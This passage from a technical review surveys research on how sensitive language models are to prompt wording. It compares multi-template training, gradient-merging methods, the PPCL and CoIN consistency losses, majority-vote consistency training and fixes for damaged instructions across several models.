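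On Llama3.1-8B, the average score barely changed and the worst-template score fell by 3 to 6 points. The paper's explanation is that the model already did well after single-template training, which left less room for improvement, and that it did most of its learning in the first 1,000 steps. During those steps, its score on the training tasks rose from 0.06 to between 0.55 and 0.65. The starting score was low because the untrained model mostly did not answer in the required format.

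The paper recommends either full shuffling or one template per batch. It reports that one template per batch gives the most reliable gains on the worst templates, and this schedule also gave the small models their highest averages. However, the paper's table shows that putting all templates together did slightly better with the worst templates on both small models. The authors still rank that option lower, noting that it reduces the score with the best template. On Llama3.2-1B, the best-template score was 0.608 with all templates together, compared with 0.634 for one template per batch.

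A large gap between the best and worst template remained under every method. Averaged over the four models, the gap was 57% of the average score with single-template training and 40% to 47% with the methods that use several templates. Training on many wordings therefore reduced the relative gap on unseen tasks by about a quarter.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt was competitive with training on only one of the four models. With these examples, the untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 0.660, which was higher than after training with one template per batch but lower than after full shuffling. The other three models did much worse with solved examples than after training. The solved examples also had an advantage in this comparison, because they came from the test datasets, which the trained models had not been trained on.

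### Answers in the wrong words

Guessing among the permitted answers would give an average score of about 0.42 over the 11 test datasets. After single-template training, Llama3.2-1B scored 0.210 with the worst templates, so it was probably writing something other than a permitted answer much of the time.

Probability ranking gives the model the list of answers, which removes this kind of failure. By that measure, the worst-template accuracy of Llama3.2-1B was 40% after single-template training and 42% with one template per batch. The gain was less than 2 points, compared with 15 for written answers. Ranking can hide real sensitivity, and scores this close to guessing leave little room to compare the training methods. But the result suggests that the model learned to answer in the expected words more than to choose the right option.

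Sadrieh's thesis supports this with different evidence. Templates for the same dataset can require different answer words, such as "yes" in one and "true" in another. The thesis therefore also reports scores on only the largest group of templates in each dataset that require the same answer words. I call these matching templates below.

| Model, after full shuffling | Best-to-worst gap, all test templates | Best-to-worst gap, matching templates |
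|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 31 points | 13 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 points | 9 points |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22 points | 7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 28 points | 13 points |

The gap falls by more than half on every model. Having fewer templates reduces any gap somewhat, but the average number drops only from about ten to seven. Much of what looks like sensitivity to wording on these tests may be difficulty with an unfamiliar set of answer words. The models in the thesis had trained only on matching templates, which may have made this difficulty worse.

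### The gain on trained tasks and on unseen tasks

The thesis also tested the models on new examples from the training tasks, using the same templates as in training. The next table shows how many points full shuffling added to the score on the worst template, compared with training on the first template of each dataset.

| Model | Trained tasks, matching templates | Unseen tasks, matching templates | Unseen tasks, all templates |
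|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | +19.1 | +6.0 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +16.1 | +7.8 | +6.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +18.3 | +6.2 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +2.8 | −0.8 |

Only a third to a half of the gain carries over to unseen tasks, even when all the templates expect the same answer words. Less carries over with the full set of templates.

The comparison slightly favours the shuffled model on the trained tasks, because it was trained on every template in the test, while the single-template model was trained on only one. On the unseen tasks, every template is new to both models. The drop therefore combines the effects of a new task and new templates, which these experiments can't separate. PAFT suggests that new templates alone do less damage, at least when they resemble the old ones and the model has trained on hundreds.

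The models' probabilities changed in the same uneven way. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* measures how much the probabilities for the first word of an answer differ between templates, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. On trained tasks, full shuffling cut the divergence by 60% to 78%, depending on the model. On unseen tasks, the divergence fell by about a fifth on the two larger models, stayed the same on Qwen3-0.6B and rose by about a fifth on Llama3.2-1B.

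So the models mostly learned that particular phrasings of particular tasks are equivalent. Some general ability also carried over, since the averages on unseen tasks rose for all four models.

### Full shuffling or one template per batch?

The paper recommends both schedules, with a slight preference for one template per batch. In the thesis, full shuffling had the highest average of the three multi-template schedules on three of the four models, and Sadrieh recommends it over one template per batch. Sadrieh's explanation is that mixing templates within a batch helps the model generalise, but several versions of the same example in one batch interfere with each other. Full shuffling mixes the templates and rarely puts two versions of an example in the same batch.

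The two works share an author, the four models and nearly all the data, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between works by separate teams. Their disagreement is more informative, because it indicates how far the results depend on details of the set-up.

One such detail is the choice of training templates. The thesis trained only on matching templates and left out the 10 of 48 datasets that had fewer than three of them. The paper used all the templates for its main comparison but also includes a run with full shuffling on matching templates, which should closely resemble the run in the thesis.

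| Full shuffling, matching templates only | Average in the paper | Average in the thesis | Worst template in the paper | Worst template in the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.531 | 0.522 | 0.311 | 0.309 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.416 | 0.441 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.473 | 0.523 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.663 | 0.599 | 0.477 | 0.434 |

The averages for Qwen3-8B differ by more than 6 points between two versions of nearly the same experiment. Within the paper, the three multi-template schedules never differ by more than 1.5 points on average for any model. The choice of schedule therefore matters less than whatever changed between the two versions, and neither preference is well supported.

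The result for Llama3.1-8B is unsettled for the same reason. Full shuffling and one template per batch both lowered its worst-template score in the paper but raised it in the thesis, from 0.495 to 0.523 and 0.528. Reading only one of the two works would give the wrong level of confidence about larger models.

### More templates or better ones?

Writing templates takes work, so replacing several ordinary ones with one good one would be useful. Sadrieh tested this on the two small models, first by varying the number of templates per dataset. The table shows scores for Llama3.2-1B on the unseen tasks, with per-example variance calculated only on solvable examples.

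| Templates per training dataset | Average score | Worst-template score | Per-example variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.481 | 0.274 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.326 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.269 | 0.120 |
| All matching templates (5.3 on average) | 0.522 | 0.309 | 0.114 |
| All templates (6.3 on average) | 0.541 | 0.375 | 0.114 |

Training on more templates lowered the variance, and adding the second template lowered it most. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average score rose with each addition, from 0.521 with one template to 0.548 with all the matching ones. On the other model, going from two templates to three lowered the average by almost 4 points, perhaps because the third template was a poor one, since models trained on it alone also did worse than those trained on the second. On the trained tasks, both models improved steadily with diminishing returns, much as PAFT's models did.

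The run in the last row added one more template per dataset, but it also restored the ten missing datasets and the templates that expect different answer words. Its gain of nearly 7 points in the worst-template score therefore may not break the pattern. If unfamiliar answer words cause much of the remaining gap, training on a greater variety of them should help more than adding another paraphrase that expects the same answer. These experiments didn't test the two kinds of addition separately.

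Sadrieh then used only one template and varied which one it was. For each dataset, the "best" and "worst" templates were the ones with which a model trained with full shuffling had scored highest and lowest.

| Single template used in training | Average, Llama3.2-1B | Average, Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| The first in the list | 0.481 | 0.521 |
| Picked at random | 0.494 | 0.523 |
| The "best" | 0.449 | 0.532 |
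| The "worst" | 0.421 | 0.541 |
| Full shuffling of all matching templates | 0.522 | 0.548 |

On Llama3.2-1B, training on the "best" template gave a lower average than training on a random one. On Qwen3-0.6B, the "worst" template beat the "best". A template that a trained model handles well is evidently not always a good one to train on. A model might even learn less about handling other templates from clear, easy ones, though the Llama result doesn't fit that idea. None of the single templates matched full shuffling.

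PAFT, by a different team, reports similar results. On WinoGrande, fine-tuning with the prompt that had scored highest on the training data gave an average accuracy of 67% across the test prompts, compared with 78% for fine-tuning with a human-written prompt and 82% for fine-tuning with many prompts.

### When templates pull the weights in different directions

For each batch, training computes a gradient, which shows whether increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and how strongly. Computing a separate gradient for each template shows whether the templates would move the weights in the same direction. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* and the thesis both did this for the two Llama models, training with all templates together. For 57% of the weights in Llama3.2-1B and 64% of the trainable weights in Llama3.1-8B, at least two templates had gradients with opposite signs.

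Averaging such gradients partly cancels them. If one template's gradient would change a weight by +3 and another's by −3, the average is zero and the weight doesn't change. Overall, averaging reduced the gradients' size by 18% to 20%. The conflict was strongest in the first layers and weakened with depth. In the attention part of Llama3.1-8B, which passes information between words, the share of weights with conflicting gradients fell from 81% in the first layer to 57% in the last. This fits the idea that early layers respond more to the wording and later ones more to the meaning.

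The 57% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a weight counts as conflicted if even one template's sign differs from the rest. The figure therefore rises with the number of templates. If five templates had random signs, they would conflict on 94% of the weights. If each independently matched a common direction 85% of the time, they would still conflict on about 56%. The full gradients also pointed in broadly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

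According to the paper, one template per batch works better because conflicting gradients are never combined in the same update. But the updates all change the same weights, so one update can still undo part of the previous one.

### Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE

Sadrieh therefore tried to resolve the conflict directly. Prompt-TIES adapts TIES, a technique for merging several separately trained models into one, and applies it to the gradients of different templates at every update:

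1. **Separate.** Put all templates of each example into the batch, and calculate one gradient per template.
2. **Trim.** In each gradient, keep the 80% of entries with the largest size and set the rest to zero.
3. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining entries. The sign of the total becomes the chosen sign.
4. **Average.** For each weight, average only the entries with the chosen sign, and use the result for the update.

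For a single weight, let $u_l$ be the trimmed entry of template $l$. The chosen sign $s$ and the merged value $u$ are

$$s = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_l u_l\Big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{sum of all } u_l \text{ with sign } s}{\text{number of } u_l \text{ with sign } s}.$$

Suppose three templates have entries of +4, +3 and −2 for the same weight, and trimming removes none of them. Ordinary averaging gives about 1.67. Prompt-TIES adds the entries to get +5, and because that sum is positive, it drops the −2 and averages +4 and +3 to get 3.5.

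The sign of the merged value depends on the sum of the entries, not on how many templates have positive or negative entries. Entries of +1, +1 and −5 sum to −3, so the sign is negative and the merged value is −5, even though two of the three entries are positive.

Prompt-DARE changes only the trimming. It drops a random 20% of the entries in each gradient and divides the rest by 0.8. An entry of 4 therefore becomes 5 if it is kept, and its expected value is still 4. Both methods need memory for one full gradient per template, which Sadrieh handled by splitting the gradients across processors.

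The table shows the per-example variance on the unseen tasks, again for solvable examples only.

| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B (LoRA) | Qwen3-8B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All templates together | 0.119 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Full shuffling | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Prompt-TIES | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.033 |

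On the two small models, both methods roughly halved the variance. The average score fell slightly on Qwen3-0.6B, where Prompt-TIES scored 0.541 and full shuffling 0.548. On Llama3.2-1B, it fell by 2 points with Prompt-TIES and 4 with Prompt-DARE.

The reduction in variance from Prompt-TIES carried over to unseen tasks almost in full, unlike the other gains from multi-template training. Compared with pooling all templates and averaging their gradients as usual, Prompt-TIES lowered the small models' variance by 49% and 53% on trained tasks, and by 44% and 50% on unseen ones.

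Under probability ranking, however, the improvement nearly disappears. Llama3.2-1B's variance was 0.165 after full shuffling and 0.151 after Prompt-TIES, and Qwen3-0.6B's was 0.064 and 0.063. The methods seem to have made the written answers more uniform without making the models' rankings of the options much more stable. That still helps people who read the written answers, but the benefit may not extend to longer texts.

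The worst templates hardly benefited. On Llama3.2-1B, the worst-template score was 0.304 with Prompt-TIES, compared with 0.309 for full shuffling and 0.369 for one template per batch. The six COPA questions from the start of the report show how variance can fall without much change in these scores. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all seven templates on four of the six questions, including the one about the engaged couple, which it always got wrong. It still got five questions right with the best template, and got three right with the worst instead of two.

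On the 8-billion-parameter models, the merging methods no longer had the lowest variance. On Llama3.1-8B, Prompt-TIES still had a lower variance than full shuffling, but PPCL, which penalises inconsistent answers in the training loss, had an even lower one, 0.022. On Qwen3-8B, neither merging method made a difference, and a model trained on one template per dataset had the lowest variance, 0.029.

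Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, citing model-merging research, which found that separately trained LoRA updates are hard to combine weight by weight. The comparison is imperfect, because here the gradients from all the templates update the same added matrices. Size is another possible cause, since the larger models had much less variance to remove. Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, or LoRA on one of the small ones, would show which explanation is right.

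## Do training objectives that reward consistent answers carry over?

Multi-template training never compares a model's answers across templates, so some researchers add a term to the training loss that measures how differently the model treats equivalent prompts. A consistency loss, such as PPCL, compares the probabilities the model gives to its answers, while a contrastive loss, such as CoIN, compares its internal vectors. Both methods did well in their original 2024 papers, but on tasks the models had trained on.

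### PPCL: penalising different probabilities

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPCL, a training method for voice assistants. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent (setting an alarm) and label the details, or slots ("five am" is a time and "this week" a date). PPCL pairs each training request with a copy that has been paraphrased or had words replaced by synonyms or sound-alikes. Sound-alikes imitate speech-recognition errors and can mislead a model badly. "Give me more lite" is a request to turn up the lights, but the model took "give mi moore lite" as a request to find an email contact called "mi moore".

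For each request and its copy, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{altered}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{JS}} .$$

The first two terms are ordinary losses that reward the right answer to each version. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's output probabilities under the two versions. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, it is

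$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

Suppose the model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 under the original wording, and 0.6 and 0.4 under the altered one. The midpoint $m$ is (0.75, 0.25). The first sum is about 0.072 and the second about 0.054, so the divergence is about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693.

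The divergence does not depend on which answer is right. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.9 under both wordings has a divergence of 0, so PPCL keeps the two ordinary losses.

On MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants, the alterations cut the intent accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model by 9% to 17% and its slot score by 10% to 41%. The table shows how much of this loss each version of the training recovered, averaged over the three kinds of alteration.

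| Added to ordinary fine-tuning | Intent | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence term only | 9% | 15% |
| Altered copies with their answers | 46% | 49% |
| Both (PPCL) | 59% | 69% |
| About ten times as many altered copies, no divergence term | 58% | 59% |

Most of the benefit came from training the model on altered requests with their answers, which is close to multi-template training. The divergence term did little by itself but added 13 to 20 percentage points when combined with the altered requests. It also reduced the data needed, since in five of six comparisons PPCL matched or beat training on ten times as many altered requests.

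The test requests were new, but the task and the kinds of alteration were the same as in training. Qiang and colleagues expected the method to work on other tasks but left testing this for later research.

### CoIN: bringing equivalent prompts together

In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) work on the model's internal vectors instead. Their method, CoIN, builds two kinds of pairs. Matching pairs have the same input and answer but differently worded instructions, while non-matching pairs have the same instruction but different inputs and answers.

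| | Instruction | Sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | Is this sentence grammatical? | The dog is asleep. | Yes |
| Matching | Decide whether this is correct English. | The dog is asleep. | Yes |
| Non-matching | Is this sentence grammatical? | The dog are asleep. | No |

The non-matching example looks more like the starting example than the matching one does, so a model that groups prompts by wording will get these pairs wrong. The team also tried using examples from other tasks as the non-matching ones. Models already separate different tasks well, so they soon had little left to learn from this version of the loss, and it improved robustness only slightly.

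Let $h$ be the model's vector for the starting example, $h^+$ the vector for the matching one, and $h^-_j$ the vectors for the non-matching ones. With $\text{sim}$ as cosine similarity, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\ln \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h, h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h, h^-_j)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.05 in the paper, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. If the matching similarity is 0.9 and a single non-matching similarity is 0.8, the loss is about 0.13. If both are 0.9, it rises to 0.69. Training adds this loss to the ordinary one, weighted to be of comparable size.

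Yan and colleagues used CoIN to train Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, on 25 datasets. They tested it on ten datasets with unfamiliar instructions, some of them altered by typos, word substitutions, random strings or paraphrasing. They report that accuracy was on average 2.5 points higher than with ordinary training on the same data, although the gains they list for the five groups of instructions average 2.9. The standard deviation across instructions fell by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

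CoIN's gains depended on the task. It added 6.3 points on judging grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but only 1.4 on sentiment and 1.7 on judging whether one statement follows from another. The team suggests that similarity between vectors helps more directly with grammar and paraphrases than with reasoning about two statements.

All of these tasks had appeared in training. Yan and colleagues did this to separate the effect of new instructions from that of new tasks. On the scale at the start of the report, both original papers therefore test only new wordings of familiar tasks.

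### Both methods on unseen tasks

*Prompt-Robust Language Models* and Sadrieh's thesis repeat both methods with the same 48 training datasets and 11 unseen test datasets as in the previous section. Their version of PPCL does not treat any one wording as the original, so it averages the divergence over every pair of templates.

PPCL and CoIN require that equivalent prompts have the same answer, so both were trained only on matching templates. The fairest comparison is with full shuffling of the same templates. The table shows the average and worst-template scores that *Prompt-Robust Language Models* reports for the unseen tasks.

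| Training | Llama3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffling, matching templates | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.634 / 0.473 | 0.663 / 0.477 |
| PPCL | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.649 / 0.470 | 0.659 / 0.480 |
| CoIN | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.643 / 0.530 | 0.673 / 0.480 |

Averaged over the four models, PPCL scores 0.004 below full shuffling and CoIN scores 0.005 below it. Both methods still beat training on a single template on average, but the variety of templates can explain that gain.

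The two exceptions are both on larger models. CoIN has the highest average of any method on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, but this lead disappears under probability ranking, where all the methods are within 0.3 points of each other. PPCL's lead on Llama3.1-8B is firmer. It has the highest average under both scoring rules, and under ranking it reaches 58.7%, compared with 56.4% for full shuffling of all templates. In Sadrieh's thesis, PPCL leads on this model by every measure, including per-example variance.

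The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, may explain part of both exceptions. Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned it separately for each loss. They trained Llama3.1-8B with PPCL at twice the rate they used for the ordinary loss, and Qwen3-8B with CoIN at five times the rate. The rate for the ordinary loss came from single-template runs in the thesis, so it may not have been the best for full shuffling. No run of full shuffling at the higher rates is available to test this.

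PPCL's results also differ between the two works. In the thesis, it did worse than single-template training on both Qwen models by every measure, but in the paper its average was higher on both. Seleznyov and colleagues, a separate team, had also found that adding PPCL's consistency loss to LoRA lowered accuracy and increased the spread.

### PPCL lowered divergence only on familiar tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik measured the divergence between templates after training to find out whether PPCL failed because training didn't achieve its objective or because achieving it didn't help. The table shows this divergence for the first token of the answer. Lower values mean more consistent probabilities across templates.

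| Model | PPCL, trained tasks | Lowest other method, trained tasks | PPCL, unseen tasks | Lowest other method, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.102 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.069 | 0.070 |

On trained tasks, PPCL had the lowest divergence for both Llama models. On unseen tasks, it no longer had the lowest divergence for either model, and for Llama3.2-1B it had the highest of all the methods. With Qwen3-0.6B, it did not have the lowest divergence even on trained tasks. Its lead on unseen tasks with Qwen3-8B is too small to be good evidence of an advantage.

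Even where PPCL worked as intended, it added little. Full shuffling alone reduced the divergence on Llama3.2-1B's trained tasks to 0.032, and PPCL lowered it further to 0.024. A model that gives the right answer with high confidence under every template is already consistent, so PPCL's penalty is small by the time the model has learned the task.

### CoIN's separation came too late in the text

For CoIN, the corresponding measure is how much closer a question is to itself under another template than to other questions:

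$$\text{separation} = \text{average sim(same question)} - \text{average sim(different questions)},$$

where both averages compare vectors from different templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik took this measurement at the end of the answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and again at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. These are the results on the unseen tasks.

| Model | CoIN, end of answer | Highest other method, end of answer | CoIN, end of prompt | Highest other method, end of prompt |
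|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.016 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.76 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.063 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

CoIN separated questions far better than any other method at the end of the answer, even on tasks left out of its training. At the end of the prompt, its advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and it did worse than the best alternative on the Llama models.

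The vector is measured at the end of the answer, when the text already includes the right answer. In use, the model has to choose its answer before that point, so a well-organised vector there comes too late to help. CoIN's pairs may also allow a shortcut, because matching examples always share an answer and non-matching ones never do. A model could therefore lower the loss by recording which answer it has just read, without recognising that two instructions mean the same thing. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

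To fix this, Sadrieh applied the loss at the end of the prompt in the two small models. The separation there rose from 0.21 in one model and 0.08 in the other to 0.61 in both, but the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama3.2-1B and 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Per-example variance stayed the same or got slightly worse, and both models still did worse than with full shuffling.

This is consistent with Liu and Chu's finding that sensitivity falls when equivalent prompts have identical vectors. Separation can rise because different questions move apart, even if two versions of the same question get no closer. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, whereas the limit Liu and Chu derived depends on the full distance between vectors.

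### Why lower divergence is not the same as lower sensitivity

PPCL and CoIN both train on a proxy, an easily computed quantity that the designer hopes will correlate with robustness. To test whether it does, Sadrieh ranked the training methods by each proxy and by their results, then computed Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The table gives averages over the four models, with both proxies measured at the end of the prompt.

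| Proxy and result | Trained tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence and per-example variance | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Divergence and average score | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Separation and per-example variance | −0.23 | 0.06 |
| Separation and average score | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Methods with lower divergence also tended to have lower per-example variance on trained tasks, but this relationship almost vanished on unseen tasks. So even if PPCL were changed to keep divergence low on unseen tasks, its answers there might not become more stable.

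Each correlation compares only seven methods, because Sadrieh left out the single-template runs, so the exact values are uncertain. Separation at the end of the prompt correlated most strongly with the average score on unseen tasks, at 0.38, but applying CoIN's loss there showed that deliberately increasing the separation doesn't raise the score. Good training may improve both without one causing the other.

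A calculation shows how divergence and sensitivity can come apart.

| Probabilities under template A | Probabilities under template B | Divergence | Does the top answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.063 | No |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.0002 | Yes |

The loss penalises the pair in the first row about 300 times as heavily as the pair in the second, although the answer changes only in the second. Models tend to be confident on familiar tasks, so near-ties like the one in the second row are probably rare there. They may be more common on unseen tasks, which would weaken the link between divergence and variance.

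Results for Llama3.2-1B fit this. Of all the methods in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, single-template training gave this model the most similar probabilities across templates on unseen tasks, as measured by divergence at the end of the prompt, but also the lowest average score.

### How far the negative results reach

The replications test only one consistency loss and one contrastive loss, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Other losses of either kind might do better. The models started without instruction tuning, unlike Alpaca in the original test of CoIN, and a model that already follows instructions well may gain more from a loss that focuses on wording.

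The weights on the extra losses were not tuned much. CoIN used the values of Yan and colleagues unchanged on all four models. For PPCL, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several weights on the two small models and used a weight of 1 throughout. On Qwen3-0.6B, weighting agreement more heavily reduced average accuracy. Raising the weight to 10 improved the worst-template score from 0.359 to 0.367 but lowered the average from 0.509 to 0.495, and a weight of 100 cut the average to 0.353.

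Better tuning might still narrow the gaps, though it seems less likely to help CoIN, whose loss greatly changed the quantity it targeted without improving results. The evidence against PPCL is weaker, because its effect on divergence was small and it did well on one of the two larger models.

### Consistency training without labels

PPCL and CoIN train on tasks with known answers and are meant to make models more consistent on new tasks too. Swarm distillation, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains on the new task itself, using questions without labelled answers. It puts the same question into two templates and trains the model to make its probabilities under each more similar. This avoids the need for labels, but a template that leads to a wrong answer influences the predictions under other templates as much as a good one does.

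Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, try to fix this weakness with a majority vote:

1. The model answers an unlabelled question under every template.
2. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the training label. Otherwise, training skips the question.
3. The model trains towards this label under all templates.
4. An extra loss moves the probabilities of the other templates towards those of the templates that support the majority answer most confidently.

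They tested the method on the 11 datasets that the replications use as unseen tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one dataset at a time and measured agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen templates lead to the same answer. The score in the table is F1, which combines the share of true cases that a model identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct.

| Training | Change in average F1 (points) | Change in agreement (points) |
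|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Majority label only (steps 1 to 3) | +8.4 | +11.7 |
| Full method | +8.9 | +11.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the majority label. The extra consistency loss adds half a point of F1 and does not improve agreement. Similarly, most of PPCL's benefit came from training on an answer under each wording.

The majority answer can be wrong, so a model can become more consistent while performing worse. On WiC, a word-sense test, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0%, but the F1 score, already low, fell from 11.5 to 10.0. The method was also not entirely label-free, because it used labelled validation questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

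The results suggest that the benefits of these methods transfer at least partly to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues took the models trained on eight of the datasets and tested each on the ten datasets it had not trained on.

| Average change from the untrained model (points) | Dataset used in training | Other ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | +12.5 | +7.6 |
| Agreement | +15.2 | +7.5 |
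| Standard deviation of F1 across templates | −4.4 | −2.9 |

F1 rose in 74 of the 80 combinations of training and test dataset, and agreement rose in 64. Some combinations pair closely related tasks, such as two tests of whether one statement follows from another, but 57 pair different kinds of task. F1 must have risen in at least 51 of those 57, since it fell in only six combinations overall.

Between about half and two thirds of the benefit carried over, depending on the measure. This doesn't contradict the results for PPCL and CoIN, because Hejabi and colleagues compared their method with a model that had no further training, and by that standard PPCL and CoIN also transfer well. The transfer test doesn't show whether a consistency loss adds anything on unseen tasks beyond ordinary training on several templates, because they didn't test the majority label alone. They also didn't train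 on the three datasets where the method had worked worst. The model's answer was always the most probable listed option, so the test doesn't show whether freely written answers became more stable.

A user can also apply the method directly to a new task instead of relying on transfer. This requires unlabelled questions, several equivalent templates and a new round of training. The templates can differ from those used later, because training on some templates also improved results on unseen ones in tests on four of the datasets.

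Jiuding Sun and colleagues proposed a lighter form of consistency training in 2024. They add a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors that the model processes along with the ordinary text. Training adjusts these vectors so that equivalent instructions produce more similar representations inside the model. According to Hejabi and colleagues, this makes the model more robust to new phrasings. The 2026 replications didn't include soft prompts, so they don't show whether one set of vectors would work for many unseen tasks or each task would need its own. A different model would need a new set, because the vectors only have meaning for the model they were fitted to.

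## Does a fix for one kind of prompt change protect against other kinds?

The transfer tests in the previous section varied the task but mostly used one kind of prompt change, switching the template. Real prompts also contain typing errors, free rewordings and added remarks, such as a user's guess at the answer. A single fix could work for all of these if they disrupted the model in the same way. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which compares six kinds of change, points out that two of them can alter the output by a similar amount while disrupting different parts of the model. It also notes that existing robustness tests give little evidence on whether different kinds of change have effects in common.

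It isn't settled which kind of prompt change is hardest for models. Paraphrases did the least harm in the multiple-choice tests of *Brittlebench*. But *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026), which alters the articles given to fine-tuned models, treats paraphrasing as more challenging because it can change both syntax and vocabulary.

CoIN's results are mildly encouraging, since it trained on reworded instructions and its average gain came from tests that also included typos.

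### Repairing a damaged instruction

Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, compared several fixes for two kinds of changes to the instruction, leaving the text it applies to intact. The program DeepWordBug changes characters, turning "Evaluate" into "Evaluane", while TextFooler replaces words, turning "Evaluate the sentiment" into "Estimating the emotion". For each instruction, the team searched for changes that lowered accuracy as much as possible without altering the answer labels.

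They tested these remedies:

- **Self-denoising:** the model rewrites the damaged instruction, guided by three examples of repairs, and then follows its own version. It can repeat the repair up to five times.
- **Fine-tuned self-denoising:** LoRA first trains the model to make such repairs, using 2,882 pairs of damaged and clean text.
- **Representation alignment:** LoRA trains on the same pairs, but to bring the vectors of the damaged and clean text together at a middle layer.
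- **Instruction ensembling:** the model writes five repaired versions, answers under each and takes a majority vote.
- **Perplexity smoothing:** a program replaces important words with ones that make the instruction more predictable to a language model.

The tests covered Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large on three tasks: judging grammar, classifying film reviews and deciding whether a text answers a question. The score was

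$$\text{drop rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the clean instruction}} .$$

A fall from 80% to 66%, for example, gives a drop rate of 0.175. The numbers in brackets in the table show how much each fix changed the drop rate.

| Remedy | Changed characters | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.077 | 0.174 |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.015 (−81%) | 0.125 (−28%) |
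| Fine-tuned self-denoising, repeated | 0.030 (−61%) | 0.072 (−59%) |
| Representation alignment | 0.053 (−31%) | 0.113 (−35%) |
| Instruction ensembling | 0.037 (−52%) | 0.130 (−25%) |
| Perplexity smoothing | 0.110 (+43%) | 0.182 (+5%) |

Without any training, self-denoising undid most of the harm from changed characters but only about a quarter of the harm from replaced words. It did better on changed characters even though the three examples in its prompt contain only replaced words and no typos. This is probably because a misspelt word resembles the original, while a replacement such as "Estimating" looks like a word the writer meant. Some replacements also destroy the meaning, as in one of the prompt's examples, where "pair of sentences" has become "coupling of condemns".

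Fine-tuning improved protection against replaced words but weakened it against changed characters. The drop rate fell from 0.125 to 0.072 for replaced words and rose from 0.015 to 0.030 for changed characters, so the gap between the two narrowed.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that alignment and ensembling suit large changes of meaning but may not suit subtle ones. The table only weakly supports this. Alignment removed about a third of the loss in both columns, and ensembling removed a larger share of the loss from changed characters. Both methods look poor on changed characters mainly because self-denoising works so well there.

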